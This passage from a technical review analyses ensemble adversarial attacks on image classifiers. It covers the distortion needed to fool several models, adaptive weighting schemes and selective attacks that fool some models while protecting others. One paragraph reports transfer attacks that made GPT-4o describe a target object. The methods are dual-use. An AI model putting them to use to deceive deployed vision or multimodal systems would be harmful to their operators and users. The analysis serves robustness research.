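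The paper shows the distortions only in charts. The values in this table are the endpoints of the charts' axes, so they are rough upper limits, not averages. Distortion is measured per input, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Model set | Single-model attacks, top of axis | Attacks on the set, top of axis |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 hidden neurons | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, 100 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 0.06 |
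| MNIST, 1,000 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

"Very similar" is a fair description for MNIST, but less so for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack on all eight models needed the most distortion, so it probably accounts for the top of the axis. If so, it needed about twice the distortion of a single-model attack. Part of that increase may come from the choice of images. The joint attack ran only on the 4,335 test images (out of 10,000) that all eight models classified correctly, and the paper doesn't mention the same restriction for the single-model figures.

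The linear analysis suggests another reason for the difference. A fragile model adds no distortion if its alignment with the most robust model is at least the ratio of its boundary distance to that model's. In the smallest MNIST set, the axis for single models runs from 0.02 or less up to 0.07, so an alignment of about 0.3 could be enough for the most fragile model to add no distortion. On CIFAR-10, the axis runs only from 0.004 to 0.006, so no model is much more robust than the others, and even the most fragile one might need an alignment of about 0.67.

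### Six different ImageNet models

For ImageNet, Megyeri and colleagues used six pre-trained networks. The "mobile" set contained MobileNet, MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile, which are similar in size but differ in design. The "dense" set contained three DenseNets of one design, with between 8 and 20 million parameters. A third set combined all six. They demanded four label patterns:

- "Consistent" requires all the models to give the same wrong label, and the attack can choose from ten candidates.
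- "Random" gives each model its own randomly chosen wrong label.
- "Reverse" requires all the models to give the label that they jointly rank last.
- "Diverse" takes the ten lowest-ranked labels and assigns them so that the models' directions conflict as much as possible.

The joint ranking scores each label by the geometric mean of its positions in the models' own rankings, so a label in positions 1, 4 and 16 scores 4. The attack updates the ten candidates for "consistent" in every round, so it can switch targets if another label becomes easier to reach.

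Every attack succeeded, but every set needed more distortion than the single models did under all four patterns. "Consistent" needed the least distortion, and "diverse" was not reliably harder than "reverse". This last result is unexpected because choosing labels with conflicting directions should raise the distortion. If the gradients were already almost perpendicular, there may have been little alignment left to remove. "Diverse" also chose labels using only the gradients at the original image, not the boundary distances. It could even give two models the same label, and in one example two of the three mobile networks had to output "soft-coated wheaten terrier".

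The charts show root-mean-square changes per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, and again only the axis ranges are available as numbers. For single models, the axis runs from 0.08 to 0.20. For the three sets at η = 10, it runs from 0.25 to 1.75 across all the patterns, which is still under 1% of the pixel scale.

The cap made a large difference to these figures. Megyeri and colleagues tried η = 5, 10, 20 and no cap on the mobile set, and smaller caps gave smaller perturbations but took more rounds. The axis for that experiment extends to 6, so the largest perturbations with a looser cap or none were probably about three times as large as any at η = 10. The cap mattered much less on single models, except NASNetMobile. An uncapped attack therefore overshoots more on a set than on one model, which would exaggerate how much distortion each added model requires.

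PINV gave slightly larger perturbations than the other methods on the mobile set. The small difference is consistent with nearly perpendicular directions, because PINV's weights are then all positive and its solution is optimal.

### What the iteration counts suggest

Megyeri and colleagues print the average number of rounds for the "consistent" pattern at η = 10, which is more precise than the charts. If most steps are at the cap, the number of rounds roughly measures how far each attack travelled.

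If n boundaries are equally distant and lie in perpendicular directions, the linear model predicts that MAX will travel n times as far as an attack on one model, because it moves in one model's direction at a time, but will end only √n times as far from the original image. AVG and PINV should travel √n times as far, because they move in a straight line. In the table, the one-model figure is the average over the six networks, and the three-model figure is the average of the mobile and dense sets.

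| | One model | Three models | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, measured | 8.1 | 25.9 | 57.9 |
| One direction at a time, predicted | 8.1 | 24 | 48 |
| AVG, measured | 8.1 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| PINV, measured | 8.1 | 14.8 | 24.6 |
| Straight path, predicted | 8.1 | 14 | 20 |

The predictions are close for three models and somewhat too low for six. Nearly perpendicular gradients would produce roughly this result, and Liu and colleagues measured such gradients on other ImageNet models. The predictions for six models could be too low because the boundaries are curved or because all six models must agree on a label. Megyeri and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds is proportional to the number of models, but this holds only for MAX.

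Because no step is longer than 10, the counts also limit PINV's average L2 distortion on all six models to 246, or about 0.63 per colour value. That is about three times the top of the single-model axis. If each of the six boundaries were 0.20 away and the directions were perpendicular, the formula would give 0.49. The upper bound is therefore consistent with √n growth but too loose to confirm it.

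Megyeri and colleagues report that the other three patterns needed orders of magnitude more rounds than "consistent", but the chart's axis ends at 700 rounds, which is at most about 50 times as many.

### Which pattern allows a fair comparison

The single-model figures come from untargeted attacks, in which DeepFool moves the image to the nearest wrong label. Only the "consistent" pattern allows a similar choice of label. The other patterns fix a label for every model, usually a distant one, so they would need more distortion even with a single model, as targeted attacks did in the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The extra distortion for "reverse" on six models, compared with an untargeted attack on one, therefore comes from both the more difficult label and the five additional models.

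Attacking each model alone, with the same target labels as in the joint attack, would separate these two sources of distortion. Megyeri and colleagues could have done this by giving their algorithm one model and one pattern, but they report no such test. The "consistent" comparison is also imperfect, because all the models must agree and the attack considers only ten labels at a time.

The images differ as well. The single-model averages cover more than 7,000 images for each network. For the sets, the researchers started with 100 images and kept those that every member classified correctly, which left 53 for the mobile set, 74 for the dense set and 52 for all six models. The 52 images must be among the mobile set's 53, so the increase from the three mobile networks to all six almost entirely reflects the added models rather than the choice of images.

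The comparison between the mobile and dense sets is weaker. Megyeri and colleagues expected the dense set to need more distortion, because similar models should be harder to push towards unrelated labels, but the mobile set needed more. The DenseNets' similar designs could align their gradients better, which would lower the distortion needed for a shared label. But the dense set's 74 images included at least 22 that some mobile network misclassified. Those images were probably less clear-cut and easier to attack, which could explain part of the difference.

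### Why the two studies disagree

On MNIST, fooling a set of models took about as much distortion as fooling one model, but on ImageNet it took more. Megyeri (2023) presents both studies in one chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*. He stresses that the perturbations were small in both but does not explain why the results differ.

The most likely explanation is how similar the models were. Eight networks with the same structure and training set probably have well-aligned gradients, so a perturbation that fools the most robust network nearly fools the others. The ImageNet sets contained networks of different designs or very different sizes, and the iteration counts suggest that their gradients were close to perpendicular. The studies also used different images and different versions of the attack, so they don't isolate the effect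 of similarity. On CIFAR-10, the distortion seems to have roughly doubled even though the eight networks differed only in regularisation, so similarity alone may not be a reliable guide.

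## Attacks that fix the perturbation size and reweight the models

The attack of Megyeri and colleagues looks for a small perturbation that fools every model. Many other attacks fix a maximum perturbation size ε in advance and look for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. The attacker then has to decide how much weight to give each model, and the attacks below differ mainly in how they set these weights.

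### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats two operations. It takes a small step that lowers the attack loss, and if the perturbation now exceeds the budget, it replaces it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't. Under the L∞ norm, the usual step is

r ← clip(r − α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient at each pixel and keeps only its direction, so every pixel moves by α. This suits the L∞ norm, under which changing all the pixels by α costs no more than changing one. With ε = 8 and α = 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps rising goes to 103, 106 and 108, where it stops. A second clip keeps the pixel values in range. Under L2, the attack usually follows the gradient itself and shrinks a perturbation that is too long. With a budget of 4, it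 multiplies a perturbation of length 5 by 0.8.

The fast gradient sign method takes one such step with α = ε. The momentum version that won the 2017 competition takes the sign of a decaying sum of gradients.

### Why equal weights leave the hardest model unfooled

The two linear models from the discussion of summed losses have perpendicular gradients, with boundaries 1 unit away (model A) and 3 units away (model B). An L2 attack that weights them equally and has no cutoff moves equally far towards both boundaries. With a budget of 3.5, it moves 2.47 units towards each, well past A's boundary but short of B's. Moving 1.26 units towards A's boundary and 3.26 towards B's would fool both models within the same budget. As before, the equally weighted attack needs a budget of 4.24 to fool both, although a perturbation of size 3.16 is enough.

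Sign steps can make the imbalance worse. If A's gradient is 60 times as large as B's at most pixels, their sum almost always has the same sign as A's gradient. When the two gradients are unrelated, about half the pixels then move the wrong way for B, so the attack makes little progress on B.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found a similar imbalance between object detectors, which label and locate several objects in one image. The loss of YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN. A targeted attack with equal weights and an L∞ budget of 10/255 succeeded in 91.5% of cases on YOLOv3 but 27.9% on Faster R-CNN.

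To fix this, they divide each model's loss by its value on the original image, so that all the losses start equal. Success on Faster R-CNN rose to 71.1%, while success on YOLOv3 fell only to 85.7%. Joint success therefore rose from at most 27.9% to at least 56.8%. Balancing matters less when the losses are already similar in size, as they were for the segmentation models that Cai and colleagues tested. The weights are also set only once, so they aren't adjusted if a model turns out to be harder to fool than its initial loss indicated.

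### The min-max attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, let the weights change during the attack. Write Fᵢ(r) for the attack loss on model i, which falls as the attack gets closer to fooling that model. For m models, they solve

min over r, max over w: w₁F₁(r) + … + wₘFₘ(r) − (γ/2)·[(w₁ − 1/m)² + … + (wₘ − 1/m)²]

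The perturbation r must stay within the budget. The weights w must lie on the probability simplex, meaning they are nonnegative and sum to 1.

The bracketed term is a regulariser that penalises unequal weights. Without it, the inner maximisation would put all the weight on the model with the highest loss. The attack would target that model until another had a higher loss, then switch, much as MAX does in Megyeri and colleagues' attack. Wang and colleagues say this makes the procedure unstable in practice. With the regulariser and fixed losses, the best weight for model i is 1/m plus (Fᵢ − the average loss)/γ, provided no weight comes out negative. With four models and γ = 3, a model whose loss is 0.6 above the average gets a weight of 0.45. A very large γ gives equal weights again.

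The attack alternates between the perturbation and the weights:

1. Keep the weights fixed and take one PGD step on the weighted loss.
2. Keep the perturbation fixed and add β·(Fᵢ − γ(wᵢ − 1/m)) to each weight, where β is a step size.
3. Subtract the same number from every weight and set negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights sum to 1.

For example, let β = 1/50 and γ = 3, and suppose that four equally weighted models have losses of −10, −10, 5 and 5. The second step changes the weights from 0.25 each to 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.35. These sum to 0.8, so the third step adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, another round would move all the weight to the last two models. Each round computes one gradient per model, the same number as with equal weights.

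The min-max problem is closely related to finding the smallest perturbation. Suppose Fᵢ is the true label's lead over its strongest rival and there is no regulariser. The highest loss across the models can reach zero only if some perturbation within the budget takes the image to or past every model's boundary. The smallest budget that allows this is the minimum joint distortion for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. In the example with boundaries at 1 and 3 units, an exact min-max attack succeeds with any budget of at least 3.16 units.

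Real attacks have no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that their attack approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps. The proof assumes smooth losses, which ReLU networks don't strictly have, and a perturbation at a stationary point may still fail to fool some models.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues ran a 50-step untargeted attack on four MNIST networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale (51 on the 0 to 255 scale). The table gives the share of images on which the attack fooled each network, calculated from the accuracies they report, and the share on which it fooled all four.

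| Weights | Fully connected | All-convolutional | LeNet | LeNetV2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.95% | 99.93% | 58.90% | 64.97% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 97.53% | 99.63% | 92.61% | 94.19% | 90.16% |

The min-max attack did about one point worse on the easy networks and about 30 points better on the hard ones. When it failed on an image, usually only one or two networks still classified that image correctly.

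The size of the gain depended on the norm. The L0 norm in the next table counts how many pixels change.

| Norm and budget (MNIST) | Joint success, equal weights | Joint success, min-max |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 30 pixels | 84.03% | 91.97% |
| L1, 20 | 69.31% | 89.16% |
| L2, 3.0 | 69.12% | 95.31% |
| L∞, 0.2 | 48.17% | 90.16% |

On CIFAR-10, joint success against networks of the same four types was 84.36% with min-max weights and 73.29% with equal weights, at an L∞ budget of 0.05. For a second set, consisting of a fully connected network, VGG16, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, the rates were 81.17% and 70.54% at a budget of 0.03. Across both sets and all four norms, the gain from min-max weights ranged from 6 to 19 percentage points. The paper's headline improvements of 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10 are relative, and correspond to average gains of about 24 and 12 percentage points.

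The fully connected network was the hardest to fool in both CIFAR-10 sets, even though it labels only 55% of unaltered images correctly. Unless the researchers left out the images it already got wrong, almost half of the images would count as successful attacks even without a perturbation.

Part of the gain from adaptive weights may come from the choice of loss. Both attacks used a Carlini-Wagner loss with a margin of κ = 50, so the equal-weight attack kept optimizing against networks it had already fooled. Setting κ = 0, which cuts the loss off at the decision boundary, would probably have narrowed the gap, but the comparison doesn't include that setting.

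Wang and colleagues also use the weights to measure how robust each model is. In the L∞ attack on MNIST, LeNetV2's weight rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack stopped making progress against that model. The final order of the weights was LeNet, LeNetV2, fully connected, all-convolutional, which matches the order of the accuracies under the equal-weight attack. But when the researchers attacked each network separately with the fast gradient sign method, the fully connected network was by far the easiest to fool. The weights therefore reflect how a model fares in a particular joint attack and may not rank models by their boundary distances.

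### A direction that helps against every model

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, choose the weights by comparing the models' gradients. They start from an existing method that finds the weights, again on the simplex, that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step along it improves the attack on every model. If it is zero, no small step is guaranteed to improve the attack on all of them, and the method stops.

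This method is also unbalanced, because it favors models with small gradients. For two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 10, the shortest weighted average gives the smaller gradient 99% of the weight. The attack then moves almost straight along that gradient, even if its model is already fooled. Bui and colleagues observed this imbalance with four CIFAR-10 networks. EfficientNet's gradients had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the others, and it received 53% of the weight. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. It fooled all four networks at once on 25.16% of images, compared with 28.21% when the networks were weighted equally.

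The task-oriented version penalises the weight still on models the attack has already fooled. Let W be the total weight on the fooled models and u the number not yet fooled. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights of the fooled models, plus W²/u. With four equally weighted models, two of them fooled, the penalty is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, and it drops to zero when all the weight moves to the other two. At each step, the attack minimises the squared length of the average gradient plus a multiple of this penalty. A fooled model can therefore keep a small weight, which helps to stop it from predicting the true label again.

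Bui and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet18, VGG16, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet. They first trained these networks on adversarial examples, because attacks on normally trained networks succeeded too often to show a difference between the attacks. The attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table gives joint success for three losses. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and the KL loss measures how far the model's probabilities move from those on the original image.

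| Dataset and loss | Equal weights | Min-max | Shortest average gradient | Task-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 26.37% | 27.53% | 18.87% | 30.65% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 28.21% | 35.75% | 25.16% | 38.01% |
| CIFAR-10, KL | 17.44% | 19.97% | 15.69% | 20.56% |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 52.82% | 54.96% | 51.16% | 55.73% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 55.86% | 63.70% | 58.17% | 64.89% |
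| CIFAR-100, KL | 38.57% | 40.67% | 39.18% | 41.97% |

The task-oriented attack beat min-max in every row, but by only 0.6 to 3.1 points. Replacing the Carlini-Wagner loss with cross-entropy made a larger difference, raising the task-oriented attack's joint success by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. All these rates cover the full test sets and count any wrong label as a success, so they include images that all four networks mislabelled before the attack.

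Bui and colleagues argue that min-max is a poor fit for mixed architectures because a higher cross-entropy loss on one network than on another doesn't mean that the first is closer to being fooled. They found a clear link between loss and success only for the Carlini-Wagner loss. But on CIFAR-10, min-max gained 7.5 points over equal weights with cross-entropy and only 1.2 with the Carlini-Wagner loss, the opposite of what their argument would suggest. They have a stronger case for checking directly which networks have been fooled. Three other methods for resolving conflicts between gradients don't use information about which networks the attack has already fooled, and the best of them reached 30.23% on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, compared with 38.01% for the task-oriented attack.

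### Randomising over perturbations

If no perturbation within the budget fools every model, reweighting can't produce one, but randomising still helps against a defender who picks a model at random. Perdomo and Singer study this defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. By randomising, the attacker can guarantee a certain chance of success whichever model the defender picks, and the defender can also randomise to prevent the attacker from doing better than that.

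They find the attacker's strategy with an algorithm called multiplicative weights:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation within the budget that fools models with the largest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each model it fools by 1 − β, for some β between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose at random among all the perturbations found.

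Suppose the attacker can fool either of two models, A and B, but not both at once, and β = 0.5. The first perturbation fools A, so the weights become 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The second fools B, and the weights are equal again. The attack keeps alternating, so the final mixture fools each model half the time. With three models, if the attacker can fool any two at once but never all three, the mixture can fool each model two-thirds of the time.

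Joint success stays at zero in both examples because every image the attacker sends leaves at least one model correct. Randomising therefore doesn't help against a defence that compares the models' labels.

### The best response and its complexity

The difficult part of the algorithm is step 2. For linear models, Perdomo and Singer solve it exactly by finding the nearest point in each region, where a region is the set of inputs that produce one combination of predicted labels. Five models with three labels have up to 243 regions. They also prove that, for linear classifiers with two labels, deciding whether some perturbation within the budget causes exactly a given weighted loss is NP-complete when the number of models can grow.

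The problem is hard because the attacker must choose which models to fool. If one perturbation can fool all of them, the attacker doesn't have to choose, and the problem becomes convex. PGD can then get as close to a solution as the attacker wants by minimising a weighted sum of reverse hinge losses. Each model's reverse hinge loss equals the true label's lead while the model is correct and zero once it is wrong. Any perturbation that fools every model therefore makes the sum zero, whatever the weights are.

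For neural networks, Perdomo and Singer use an S-shaped function to map the true label's lead to a value between 0 and 1. This limits the influence of any single model, but it also weakens the gradient from confident models. If the true label leads by 6 points, the loss changes only about a hundredth as fast as it does when the lead is zero.

### Results on linear models and ImageNet networks

Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers to tell apart the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, each with a random 75% of the pixels set to zero. They also attacked five pre-trained ImageNet networks: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 and DenseNet161. Each test used 100 images that all five models classified correctly. The L2 budget was 1.3 on MNIST and 0.8 on ImageNet, where it amounts to about half a step per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale.

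They report the accuracy of whichever model does best on each image. Subtracting this from 100% gives the attacker's guaranteed success rate, which equals the joint success rate when the attack produces a single perturbation.

| Attack | Result of the attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack made on one model | One perturbation | 0% | 1% |
| Attack on the average of the models | One perturbation | 45% | 45% |
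| Best response to equal weights | One perturbation | 70% | 64% |
| Multiplicative weights with PGD | Mixture | 48% | 75.8% |
| Multiplicative weights with exact responses | Mixture | 83.2% | Not possible |

Equal weights did fairly well on ImageNet. The best response to them fooled all five networks on 64% of images, 19 percentage points more than an attack on the networks' averaged scores. The two attacks also used different optimisers, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference.

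On MNIST, the best response is exact and fools as many models as possible, so 70% is the highest joint success any attack could reach on those images at that budget. Randomising raised the guaranteed success to 83.2%, which means that on the other 30 images the mixture fooled each model at least 44% of the time on average. But multiplicative weights with PGD did worse than a single exact response, because adapting the weights helps little if the attack finds poor perturbations for them.

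Perdomo and Singer chose a budget between the smallest and largest distances from the images to the models' decision boundaries. A budget above the largest distance doesn't guarantee that one perturbation can fool all the models, though they say it does. For example, if two linear models have perpendicular boundaries, each 1 unit from an image, fooling both takes a perturbation of length 1.41, so a budget of 1.2 is too small even though it exceeds both distances.

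### Reading higher success as lower distortion

In the same MNIST experiment, Perdomo and Singer made a rare comparison of distortion at similar success rates. They raised the budget of each single-perturbation attack until its joint success roughly matched the mixture's 83.2%. The exact best response needed a budget of 1.57, and the attack on the average needed 2.1, or 34% more. At a budget of 1.3, these two attacks differed by 25 points of joint success. The best attack made on one model failed even at a budget of 40, because each classifier relied on mostly different pixels.

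Success rates at a single budget don't show how much more distortion the equal-weight attack needs. The results of Wang and colleagues at 0.2 imply that it needs a budget above 0.2 to reach 90% joint success on MNIST, assuming that its success rises with the budget, but the required budget could be 0.21 or 0.4. If joint success rises steeply with the budget, a gap of 42 points could correspond to a small difference in distortion.

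Wang and colleagues repeated the L∞ comparison at a range of budgets. The min-max attack was at least about as good as equal weights at every budget, and its advantage was largest between 0.15 and 0.25 on MNIST and between 0.03 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The linear example shows the same pattern. Both attacks fail with a budget below 3.16 and succeed with one above 4.24, so the weights matter only in between. The sweep supports the claim that min-max usually needs a smaller L∞ budget for the same joint success. It doesn't show that the perturbations are smaller under L2, because an L∞ budget of 0.2 allows any L2 distortion up to 5.6 on an MNIST digit.

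To measure how much more distortion an added model requires, researchers would have to vary the set of models as well as the budget. They could then compare the curves as in the earlier five-image example, but they would have to tune the number and size of steps at each budget. Because a perturbation that works within a small budget also works within a larger one, they should count each success at all larger budgets, so that the curve never falls. They could instead search for the smallest successful budget on each image, which would turn a fixed-budget attack into an approximate minimum-norm attack.

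### More models at the same budget

In a closely related experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of constraints and kept the budget fixed. They split the MNIST test images into groups and looked for one perturbation that made a single network mislabel every image in a group. Each image acts as a separate constraint, as in Fort's attack. The results below are for the all-convolutional network at an L∞ budget of 0.2.

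| Images per group | Whole group fooled, equal weights | Whole group fooled, min-max | Average success, equal weights | Average success, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.52% | 99.38% | 97.76% | 99.69% |
| 4 | 51.92% | 75.64% | 85.19% | 90.11% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 53.50% | 80.02% | 80.21% |
| 10 | 2.10% | 4.30% | 65.79% | 43.54% |

Success on whole groups falls much faster than average success. With ten images per group, the min-max attack also fooled far fewer images on average than equal weights did, though it raised success on whole groups by about 2 points. When the attack can't fool every image, min-max concentrates on the hardest ones and neglects others it could have fooled. Bui and colleagues saw a similar drop on CIFAR-10 with 20 images per group, where average success was 14.7% for min-max, 24.3% for equal weights and 30.1% for their own attack.

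Experiments with several models give similar results, although they mix joint attacks with transfer. Bui and colleagues made perturbations using ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet. These fooled all three networks on 40.97% of images, those three and VGG16 on 32.14%, and all five networks, including WideResNet, on 23.04%. The perturbations were the same throughout, so each added network could only lower joint success. An attack that used the gradients of all five networks would probably do better than 23.04%.

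Transfer to unseen models, by contrast, improves as more models are attacked. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attacked up to 64 models at once with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested the perturbations on other ImageNet classifiers. Success on these classifiers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of models attacked. To transfer, a perturbation must exploit weaknesses that many models share, and attacking more models helps to find them. The result doesn't show that the attack fooled all 64 models together.

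The 2024 study also found that plain averaging works badly for large sets of models. With up to 30 models, the average gradient shrank towards zero, which Liu and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the models. Geometry alone would cause some shrinkage, since the average of 30 perpendicular gradients of equal length is 18% as long as each one. Sign steps ignore gradient length, so the more serious problem is that the average is also nearly perpendicular to each model's gradient. Methods that reduce the variation between gradients or encourage them to align avoided the collapse.

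Increasing the perturbation budget improved transfer more for some target labels than for others. Liu and colleagues used 12 image encoders to make perturbations, then showed the perturbed images to GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o's description mentioned the target object. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised success from 58% to 99% for "cat" but only from 22% to 52% for "car". The tradeoff between success and distortion measured for one label may therefore not hold for another.

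Recent work on adaptive weights also mostly concerns transfer. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes one method that adjusts each model's weight while reducing the disparity between gradients, and another that learns the weights by reinforcement learning. It attributes high success rates to adaptive weighting. Equal weights are still used, for example in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which averages the scores of two models.

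Other researchers change which models the attack uses. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that a selective attack matched the 45.2% average transfer success of a standard attack on a group of models while using 13.3 instead of 18.4 gigabytes of memory. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) starts its set of object detectors with the two whose gradients are least alike, then repeatedly adds the detector that is least similar to its closest match in the set. This is meant to improve transfer, but by the linear estimate, such a set should also need a larger joint perturbation than a randomly chosen set if the boundary distances are similar.

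## Fooling some models while leaving others correct

An attacker may want to fool one model while another, the protected model, stays correct. For example, someone who posts photographs online might want their cloud service to recognise the people in them but an unwelcome face recogniser to misidentify them. The protected model usually classifies the original image correctly, so keeping it correct requires more distortion only if the perturbation would otherwise push the image over that model's decision boundary.

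### When protection costs distortion

A perturbation r leaves a linear model B correct as long as w_B · r < e_B, where e_B is the distance to B's nearest boundary and w_B is the unit vector pointing toward that boundary. The smallest perturbation that fools model A has length d_A and moves the image ρ·d_A toward B's boundary, where ρ is the alignment between the two models' directions. Keeping B correct therefore adds no distortion when ρ·d_A < e_B. This is always true when ρ is zero or negative, and also when the two distances are equal, unless the directions coincide.

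When protection isn't free, the best perturbation reaches A's boundary and stops just short of B's. The earlier formula for fooling two linear models when neither is free gives its length, with e_B in place of d_B. Fooling one model while protecting another can take more distortion than fooling both. In the earlier example, with boundaries at 1 and 0.3 and an alignment of 0.9, fooling both models takes a distortion of 1. Fooling only A takes 1.70, because the perturbation has to move the image to A's boundary without crossing B's.

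Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Some while Protecting Others*, write the problem as a set of inequalities of this kind and solve it for linear classifiers. Under the L1 and L∞ norms it becomes a linear programme. They point out that protection matters only when the models partly depend on the same features, because independent models need no protection and no perturbation can fool one of two strictly coupled models without fooling the other.

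### Every subset of four MNIST networks

Khan and colleagues tested selective attacks on their five convolutional MNIST networks, which differ only in their random starting weights and were each at least 95% accurate. In the main experiment, they attacked four of the networks using 25 images of the digit 0. For each image, they tried to make every non-empty subset of the four networks, 15 in all, output 9 while any others still output 0.

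They used two attacks. The first, a modified Carlini-Wagner attack, sums the squared error between each network's output probabilities and the ideal ones, which put all the probability on the demanded label. This loss suits protected models because they hardly affect the attack until they are close to misclassifying the image. With two labels, its push on a model's score is over a thousand times as strong at the boundary as when the model gives the demanded label a probability of 0.99. But the push is also weak when a network is confident in a label other than the demanded one, as the networks to be fooled are at the start. This may be why the attack converged slowly in a preliminary test with two networks. The second attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method with up to 30 steps, uses cross-entropy, which doesn't have this weakness.

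Both attacks fooled all 15 subsets on all 25 images. In a further test, the gradient sign attack also succeeded for every subset when it had to give each fooled network its own random wrong label and keep the others correct. On this small sample, an attacker could therefore fool some networks and not others, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights.

Khan and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as the sum of its absolute pixel changes. For both attacks, the average size fell as the number of fooled networks increased, although they had expected it to rise. The paper shows the averages in charts and gives numerical sizes for six example perturbations made with the original or modified Carlini-Wagner attack.

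| Networks fooled | Networks protected | Size of the example | Increase over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.45 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 33.53 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 37.96 | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 41.15 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.65 | 14% |
| 4 | 0 | 31.02 | 5% |

### Why the distortion fell

Khan and colleagues plausibly suggest that their attacks are not close to optimal. A gradient sign attack isn't designed to find the smallest perturbation, and the other attack's settings match Carlini and Wagner's L2 version, which suggests that it minimised a different norm from the one the researchers measured. But an imperfect attack produces a falling curve only if it exceeds the minimum distortion by more when it has fewer networks to fool.

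To explain that, they propose that having to leave some networks unaffected leads the search to smaller perturbations, perhaps because it preserves more of the original image. This conflicts with their own results, in which the perturbations were smallest when all four networks had to be fooled, the only case where no network had to be left unaffected.

Another explanation, which Khan and colleagues don't discuss, is that the number of constraints stayed at four, because they protected one fewer network each time they fooled one more. The earlier proof that distortion can't fall doesn't apply, because each step changed one constraint from "output 0" to "output 9". Neither constraint's set of valid perturbations contains the other's, so the true minimum distortion can rise or fall.

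A linear example shows when the required distortion falls. Suppose the input is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary of each of four models. The attack must move the input at least 1.2 toward the boundary of each model it fools and at most 0.8 toward the boundary of each model it protects. The 0.2 margins are there because a loss that rewards confident outputs pushes the input away from the boundary on both sides. The table gives the smallest L2 perturbation for two levels of alignment.

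| Models fooled | Models protected | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

With an alignment of 0.9, moving one model to 1.2 also moves the other three to 1.08, so the perturbation needs extra length to keep those three correct. Fooling all four doesn't require this extra length. With an alignment of 0.5, the same step moves the other models only to 0.6, so they stay correct without extra distortion, and each additional model to fool raises the distortion. Distortion can therefore rise or fall as the number of models to fool increases. On CIFAR-10, Megyeri and colleagues found that fooling all eight networks took more distortion than fooling one and protecting seven.

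The six example perturbations resemble the column for 0.9. In the last four rows, the increases are 29%, 40%, 14% and 5%, compared with 20%, 36%, 32% and 4% in the linear example. The distances and alignments in the linear example are invented and the norms differ, so the resemblance shows only that the explanation can produce roughly the right pattern. The explanation also depends on the networks being closely aligned, which Khan and colleagues didn't measure.

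### What happened to a network left out of the attack

Khan and colleagues tested transfer on the fifth network, which was not part of the main experiment. The network's confidence in the true label fell as the attack fooled more of the other four, even though the perturbations got smaller on average. The linear example also predicts this. With an alignment of 0.9 between all five models, the perturbations move the fifth model 0.88, 0.97, 1.07 and 1.17 units towards its boundary as the number of fooled models goes from one to four. This happens because fooling a model pushes the perturbation along a direction that all the models share, while protecting a model pulls it away from that direction.

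The preliminary test with two networks is harder to reconcile with the linear estimate, which predicts that protecting one network while fooling the other should leave a third less affected. The third network's average confidence in the true label was instead lower with protection (0.778) than after an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on one network with no protection (0.843). This result fits the researchers' explanation better. The ordinary attack used a different loss, and if the modified attack overshot by more, its larger perturbations could have disturbed the third network more.

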